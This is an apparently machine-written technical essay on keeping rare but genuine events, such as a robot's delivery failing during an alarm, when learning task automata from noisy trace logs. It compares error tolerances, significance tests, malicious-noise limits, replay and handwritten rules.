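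Ammons and colleagues point out that raw counts are a poor measure of rarity. In one of their examples, the edges into and out of a loop have counts of 5, while the edges inside the loop have counts of 10,000. Every trace must use the low-count edges, so deleting them would leave no route through the automaton. The corer therefore calculates how likely a trace is to use each edge at least once, and removes edges whose likelihood is below a cut-off.

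For comparison with the corer, an expert reviewed a learned 27-state automaton for a rule about how programs share selected text, as in copying and pasting. Without seeing the corer's results, the expert kept 12 states and deleted 15.

| Expert's decision | States | Likelihood calculated by the corer |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 9 | above 13% |
| Keep | 3 | 5%, 6% and 9% |
| Delete | 13 | below 6% |
| Delete | 2 | 13% and 20% |

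No cut-off reproduces the expert's decisions. A cut-off of 11% gets five states wrong, deleting three that the expert kept and keeping two that the expert deleted. A cut-off low enough to keep all 12 useful states also keeps at least two of the 15 unwanted ones, while one high enough to remove all 15 deletes at least a quarter of the useful states. These results cover only one rule, judged by one expert, and Ammons and colleagues thought they had too few traces to rely on the corer.

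The same experiment tested the assumption that unusual behaviour is wrong. Of the 16 programs checked, five broke the documented rule. Two of these had bugs, but the other three used the library's selection mechanism for a legitimate purpose that the documentation did not cover.

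## Telling a rare event from an error, and keeping it

The case for a single tolerance rests on four premises:

1. Errors fall on traces at random, whatever happened in them.
2. The designer knows how often errors occur.
3. A disagreement that is rarer than the errors is therefore probably an error.
4. Losing a real rule and learning a false one are equally bad.

Each of the four premises is partly right. If all four hold, the learner can safely ignore any disagreements, up to the number the error rate predicts.

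### Do errors fall at random?

People and detectors make more mistakes in some situations than in others. Diochnos gives the example of human experts, who find some cases harder to label. Errors tend to be more common in rare cases. *CARE* (2026), which studies classifiers trained on many examples of some classes and few of others, notes that wrong labels are typically more frequent in the rare classes. When Parac and colleagues trained classifiers as detectors, the one for obstacles, which cause the dead ends, was the least accurate.

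Unequal class sizes alone can produce the same pattern. Suppose 5% of the goal records and 5% of the dead-end records in the running example have their labels swapped. Thirty successes then make up 14% of the records labeled as dead ends, while ten dead ends make up less than 2% of those labeled as successes.

A defender of the premise can answer that learning doesn't need fully random errors. The error rate can vary between kinds of trace if it stays below one half for each. Diochnos also presents a stronger result by Sloan. Records are selected at random, each with the same probability below one half, and an adversary decides which of the selected records to flip. Choosing the hypothesis with the fewest disagreements still works, and needs no more examples than it would with random noise.

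If every selected label in a sample starts out wrong and the adversary corrects some of them, each correction removes one disagreement between the true hypothesis and the sample. A false hypothesis either loses one disagreement too or gains one, so the true hypothesis's lead over it stays the same or grows by two.

The result no longer holds if the adversary can also choose which records to alter. In another example from Diochnos, an adversary flips just over half of the labels in selected groups of examples, and the learner mislabels every example in those groups. To cause an error of ε, the adversary has to change only slightly more than ε/2 of the labels. For the alarm deliveries, that is six records in 1,000. A detector with a consistent fault can do similar damage without an adversary, as Ye and colleagues found with structured noise.

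### Is a rare disagreement probably an error?

With 5% outcome errors, the automaton without the alarm disagrees with about 59 of the 1,000 records. Between nine and ten of these are genuine alarm failures and the rest are errors, so a disagreement picked at random has an 84% chance of being an error.

But the learner has to decide whether a pattern is real, and evidence for a pattern accumulates. A delivery during an alarm has a 5% chance of being recorded as a failure if alarms don't matter, and a 95% chance if they do. Each recorded failure therefore multiplies the odds that alarms matter by 19. A designer who starts out thinking there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that alarms matter should raise it to 2% after one failure, 27% after two, 87% after three and 99% after four. So the premise holds for an event seen once but not for one seen four times with the same result, even though both are far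 rarer than the errors.

Researchers in other areas of machine learning face the same problem. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says that the need to separate atypical examples from noise is under-appreciated, and that some methods filter out rare but valid examples as outliers. *TailedCore* (2025) describes a trade-off in systems that learn to spot defects in images. Concentrating on the most common image features removes the defects from the training data but also loses most of the information about rare classes, while collecting the most varied features keeps both.

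A designer may not need one error rate for the whole log. The rate that matters for judging deliveries with an alarm is how often someone records a successful delivery as a failure, and the designer can estimate this from deliveries without an alarm.

### Are the two mistakes equally bad?

Let *p* be the probability that a rule is genuine. Keeping the rule is the better choice if

*p* × cost of losing a real rule > (1 − *p*) × cost of keeping a false one

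If the two mistakes are equally bad, *p* has to exceed 50%. If losing the rule is 50 times as bad as the other mistake, *p* only has to exceed 2%. The designer above would then keep the alarm rule after two failures instead of three.

However, a robot can be too cautious. With an alarm specificity of 0.99, about 70 deliveries contain an alarm report between pickup and delivery, and only ten of those alarms are real. A robot that keeps the coffee after every report gives up 60 successes to avoid ten failures. With rewards of 1 and −1, this lowers its total reward. It would raise the total only if the penalty for a failure were more than six times the reward for a success.

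This argument concerns how the robot should respond to an unreliable report, but it does not justify leaving the rule out of the automaton. Without the rule, the robot can't take the alarm into account, so it can't weigh a 14% chance of a real alarm against the value of a delivery.

### Comparing matching traces

The designer can compare traces that match in everything the current automaton uses and differ only in the disputed event, rather than measure how common a disagreement is in the whole log. In the running example, these are the 610 deliveries in which the robot picks up coffee, meets no obstacle and reaches the office. If the alarm is irrelevant, deliveries with and without an alarm report should fail equally often.

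The table applies this test to three versions of the log. All other detectors are perfect, and the alarm detector misses nothing.

| Errors in the log | What to count | Observed | Expected if alarms don't matter | Probability of a result this extreme by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of outcomes | failures among the 10 deliveries with an alarm | 10 | 0.5 | 1 in 10 trillion |
| False alarms, specificity 0.99 | alarm reports among the 10 failed deliveries | 10 | 2 | 1 in 17 million |
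| Both | failures among the 119 deliveries with an alarm report | 15 | 6 | 1 in 1,100 |

If outcome errors were the only cause, the probability of ten wrong records in a row would be 0.05¹⁰. If one of the ten real failures had been misrecorded as a success, the probability of nine wrong records out of ten would still be only about 1 in 50 billion. The ten failures look unimportant by overall frequency, because the log contains roughly 50 wrong outcomes.

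A detector with a specificity of 0.99 gives at least one false alarm in about 109 of the 600 successful deliveries. Far more successes than failures therefore contain an alarm report, but only 18% of successes do, compared with all ten failures. The probability in the table is the chance that ten deliveries drawn at random from the 610 would all be among the 119 with a report (Fisher's exact test).

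When both kinds of error occur, the 119 deliveries include 109 true successes, about five of which are recorded as failures, and ten true failures, nine or ten of which are recorded correctly. The number of recorded failures clearly exceeds the expected six, but the excess is much less dramatic. The figure of 1 in 1,100 also assumes that the designer knows the outcome-error rate. If that rate must be estimated from the 491 deliveries without an alarm report, about 25 of which are recorded as failures, the probability rises to about 1 in 210.

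A designer who tests many propositions will find some striking results by chance. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. At an overall threshold of 5%, the result with both kinds of error remains significant for up to about 50 tests if the error rate is known, and about ten if it is estimated. The running example has four propositions, which is within both limits. But the order of events can also matter, and the eight propositions in OfficeWorld form 56 ordered pairs, which is too many. The other two results would remain significant with hundreds of thousands of tests.

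Matching alarms to deliveries more precisely also helps. An alarm can only spoil a delivery if it sounds between pickup and delivery. Counting only deliveries with an alarm reported in that window leaves about 70, with some 12 recorded failures where three or four would be expected. The probability of seeing so many failures by chance falls from 1 in 1,100 to about 1 in 6,000. The designer must choose the window before looking at the results, or count every window tried as another test. A cleaner approach is to search for candidate rules in one half of the log and test only the best one on the other half, although this also halves the evidence.

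The choice of test also matters. The state-merging method ALERGIA makes a similar comparison automatically, but its inequality is cautious because it has to hold for any pair of frequencies. With false alarms alone, 86% of the 70 deliveries with a report in the window succeed, against 100% of the others. At a 5% significance level, ALERGIA would merge the two states because it would need a difference of 22 percentage points to keep them apart. Yet the exact test puts the probability of this pattern at about 2 in 10 billion.

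A significant result shows that the alarm report and the failures are connected, but not why. The result would look the same if the person keeping the log mistakenly recorded every alarm trip as a failure. Even with a significant result, a learner that minimises disagreements will leave the alarm out, because with both kinds of error, 104 of the 119 deliveries with an alarm report are recorded as successes.

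### A limit that more data can't remove

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) distinguishes benign noise, which affects all examples in the same way, from adversarial noise. Kearns and Li studied adversarial noise in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. In their model, each example is genuine with a fixed probability, and otherwise an adversary who knows the true rule and the learner's internal state may replace it with anything. Kearns and Li argue that real errors can be infrequent and still corrupt the data in unpredictable ways, for instance when transmission equipment fails in bursts.

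Kearns and Li prove that if the malicious error rate reaches

ε / (1 + ε)

no learner can guarantee an error below ε. This holds for any amount of data and computing time, and for all but trivial sets of candidate rules. They illustrate it with a learner that is to be 90% accurate, which can cope with less than about 10% malicious errors.

Diochnos's proof applies directly to the alarm. Suppose a log contains 1,000 genuine traces, ten of which record failed deliveries during alarms, and an adversary adds ten forged records of successful deliveries during alarms. The log now shows ten failures and ten successes during alarms. It would look the same if alarms were harmless and the adversary had forged the failures. The two cases can't be told apart from the records, and a larger log would not help because it would contain failures and successes in the same proportion. The forged share is 10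 in 1,010, which equals ε/(1 + ε) for ε = 1%.

An event rarer than the malicious errors therefore can't be learned reliably from the log alone. If 5% of records could contain anything, every event that affects fewer than about 5.3% of traces is at risk. But Kearns and Li show that, given enough data, choosing a hypothesis with close to the fewest disagreements works if the malicious error rate is below ε/4. For ε = 1%, that means fewer than one bad record in 400.

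Between these two rates, learning may be possible but require many examples. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* proves that the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as ε/Δ², ignoring logarithmic factors, where Δ is the gap between the error rate and the limit. For ε = 1%, this term is 400 when the error rate is 0.5 percentage points below the limit, 10,000 at 0.1 points and 1,000,000 at 0.01 points.

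The limit does not apply to random errors, such as those from ordinary sensors, because no adversary chooses them. But an agent that benefits from an error will tend to return to the place that causes it, so the errors in its log may not stay random.

Kearns and Li also show why a learner needs both successes and failures in its log, even when the errors are random. With both, it can in principle handle any outcome-error rate below one half. If it sees only the traces recorded as successes, the limit drops to ε/(1 + ε) again, because a failure misrecorded as a success looks just like a rare kind of success. A well-trained robot seldom fails, so its recent log is nearly all successes, which is one reason to keep old failures.

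### Traces that the learner must explain

When the log isn't enough to tell a rare event from an error, the designer can use a trace that someone has checked. Giving that trace an infinite penalty forces ILASP, Prob-IRM's rule learner, to explain it. Parac and colleagues illustrate the effect with two small examples that require a rule of length 2. ILASP learns the rule when the penalties are infinite, but when they are 1 it returns an empty program, which leaves one example unexplained and scores 1 instead of 2.

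A designer who has watched an alarm delivery fail could enter {coffee}, {alarm}, {office} as a dead end with an infinite penalty. The designer should enter this one exact trace rather than ten random samples, since most of those could be wrong. The prefix {coffee}, {alarm} should also be entered as an incomplete trace with an infinite penalty. Otherwise, the learner could use one fewer edge by moving to the dead end as soon as the alarm sounds. These two examples would keep the alarm rule in the automaton at any budget, however many unchecked traces contradict it.

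The checking has to be right, though, because wrong traces with infinite penalties cause the same problems as in exact learning. Prob-IRM gives all its examples finite penalties, so its experiments don't show how well a mixture of finite and infinite penalties would work.

### Class weights and retained examples

The class weights in Prob-IRM give each outcome the same total weight, but they help only if the rare event has an uncommon outcome. They can't distinguish the ten alarm deliveries from the 190 collisions. They also amplify errors in the smaller class. In the earlier calculation, 14% of recorded dead ends were really successes, and each of these errors would count more than twice as much as a recorded success.

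The artificial traces that Prob-IRM generates from its current automaton offer another kind of protection. To create them, Prob-IRM lists every path from the start to the goal or the dead end, then forms every subsequence of the events on each path and labels it with the outcome the automaton gives it. From the path coffee, alarm, office, it produces seven examples:

- the full sequence, a dead end
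- coffee then office, a goal
- five shorter or partial sequences, all incomplete.

These examples support the alarm branch even if the robot no longer encounters any alarms. Parac and colleagues showed in ablations that class weights and artificial traces both speed up learning, but they tested only tasks without rare exceptions, so their results provide little evidence about whether either method would preserve a rare exception.

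Generated examples can preserve mistakes in the same way. Suppose an early automaton wrongly treats every alarm as an immediate failure. It then generates the trace {coffee}, {alarm} with the label "dead end", when the correct label is "incomplete". The published algorithm generates examples after every episode and never deletes them when a new automaton replaces the old one. If each repetition counts as another copy with a quarter of a recorded example's weight, 1,000 episodes add 250 units of weight to the mistake before class weighting. Ten real alarm deliveries, sampled ten times each, can add at most 100 units to the correct label.

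Verginis and colleagues instead delete all stored traces when their map of the propositions changes significantly. This removes evidence of rare events along with old errors. At one alarm delivery per 100 episodes, replacing ten lost records would take about 1,000 episodes. If the log also kept the squares the robot visited, the agent could relabel the old traces with the new map instead of deleting them.

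### Separate tolerances, weighted by harm

A designer can also set a separate tolerance for each outcome or proposition. *CARE* supports this for classifiers. A classifier is less confident about classes it has seldom seen, so a single confidence threshold rejects a disproportionate share of valid examples from rare classes. *TailedCore* also handles rare classes separately from common ones.

Suppose the alarm detector is perfect and 5% of outcomes are wrong. An overall cap of 6% lets the learner drop the alarm, as shown earlier. A second cap could allow at most three errors among the ten alarm deliveries. The correct automaton would meet this cap 99.9% of the time, and the one without the alarm almost never would. The second cap has to be as loose as 30% because chance variation is large in a group of ten.

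This works badly when the alarm detector is unreliable. With 60 false alarms and 10 real ones, a cap on this group would favour the automaton without the alarm rule.

The designer can reverse that by multiplying the penalty for each failed alarm delivery by a factor that reflects how serious the failure is. In Prob-IRM, with the readings taken at face value and a budget of 3,200, a factor of about 2.2 is enough for the ten failures to outweigh the 60 false alarms and the length of the branch.

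A large factor leaves less of the budget for the rest of the task, since the penalties still have to add up to the same total. With a factor of 50, the ten alarm deliveries would take 46% of the budget, and the share for all successful deliveries would fall from 33% to 18%. At a low budget, the learner might then drop an ordinary route to the goal. The factor also raises the weight of any success misrecorded as an alarm failure. No experiment discussed here has tested such harm weights on task automata, so the figures above are calculations from Prob-IRM's scoring rule.

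### Replaying disputed traces

Replaying an episode gives new evidence about its outcome. If each recorded outcome has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the majority of five replays is wrong about 0.1% of the time. Only disputed traces need replaying. Replaying each of the 59 records that contradict the four-state automaton five times takes 295 episodes, compared with 5,000 for the whole log.

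Ferreira, Henry and colleagues (2023), in *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning*, tested repetition with learners that can query a system directly. The usual approach is to repeat every query and take a majority vote, to try to keep every error from the learner. Their framework is designed to handle the errors that still get through. It stores all observations outside the learner, and when a new observation contradicts an old one, it revises the store and restarts the learner from it. The learner can then rebuild its automaton without repeating tests whose results are still valid.

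They ran both approaches on models of 36 real systems with 4 to 66 states. In the mildest setting, they repeated each test five times, or up to ten times if fewer than 80% of the answers agreed. The strictest setting used 20 to 30 repetitions. The conflict-aware learners found the correct automaton in 95.5% of runs, compared with 79.5% for the standard ones, and often needed fewer repetitions. But testing still took many queries. Each run could use up to 10 million, and about two-thirds of all tests were used to check proposed automata.

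When answers conflict, the framework can keep either the most recent or the most frequent one. Neither rule by itself protects a rare event. If the alarm detector misses a real alarm, the failed delivery looks identical to 600 successful ones. They outnumber it under the most-frequent rule, and the next ordinary delivery overwrites it under the most-recent rule. Replaying helps only if the replay includes the alarm, so someone has to trigger it deliberately, preferably in a simulator or with an empty cup so that the replay isn't dangerous.

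Repetition also does not remove systematic errors. A detector that misreads one square will misread it in all five replays, and Ferreira and colleagues exclude deliberate tampering from their method's scope. A second sensor of a different type is more useful in such cases.

### Reviewing what the learner discarded

After learning, the designer can list the traces the automaton fails to explain and ask a person to check them. With 5% outcome errors, the four-state automaton fails to explain about 59 traces, far fewer than the roughly 2,300 outcomes someone would have to check to set a cap accurately enough to keep the alarm. A random sample of 16 of these traces would have about a 95% chance of including an alarm delivery.

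The pattern is easier to see if the reviewer groups the unexplained deliveries by the other propositions that occurred in them, because the alarm failures then appear together. The test on matching traces shows which groups to examine first. In the hospital billing data described earlier, an employee who knew the process could link rare patterns to particular types of case.

For Prob-IRM, the list also has to include examples whose penalties fell below the minimum, because ILASP never receives them and so can't report them as unexplained.

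The reviewer also needs evidence from outside the trace, such as video, a second sensor or someone who was there, because a record of {coffee}, {alarm}, {office}, dead end looks the same whether the failure was real or misrecorded.

### Writing known rules by hand

If the designer already knows that deliveries during an alarm count as failures, the learner doesn't need to infer this from ten traces. ILASP accepts background knowledge, a set of logical rules that it takes as given. Prob-IRM uses this to define how an automaton reads a trace, and a designer could add safety rules there. The designer could also run a small handwritten automaton for the alarm alongside the learned one and count the episode as a failure as soon as either reaches its dead end. The learner can then simplify its own automaton without affecting the safety rule.

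This is the only remedy here that works for an event that never appears in the log, such as hitting an obstacle during an alarm. The malicious-error limit also doesn't affect it, because the rule doesn't come from the data.

A handwritten rule still depends on the detectors when the robot acts, as the earlier coffee test with three noisy detectors showed. With an alarm specificity of 0.99, false alarms would trigger the rule in about one delivery in ten unless the agent tracked how likely each alarm was to be real.

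The rule may also be incomplete, as the documented rule for sharing selected text was. A designer who fixes a rule by hand should therefore still record the traces that contradict it.
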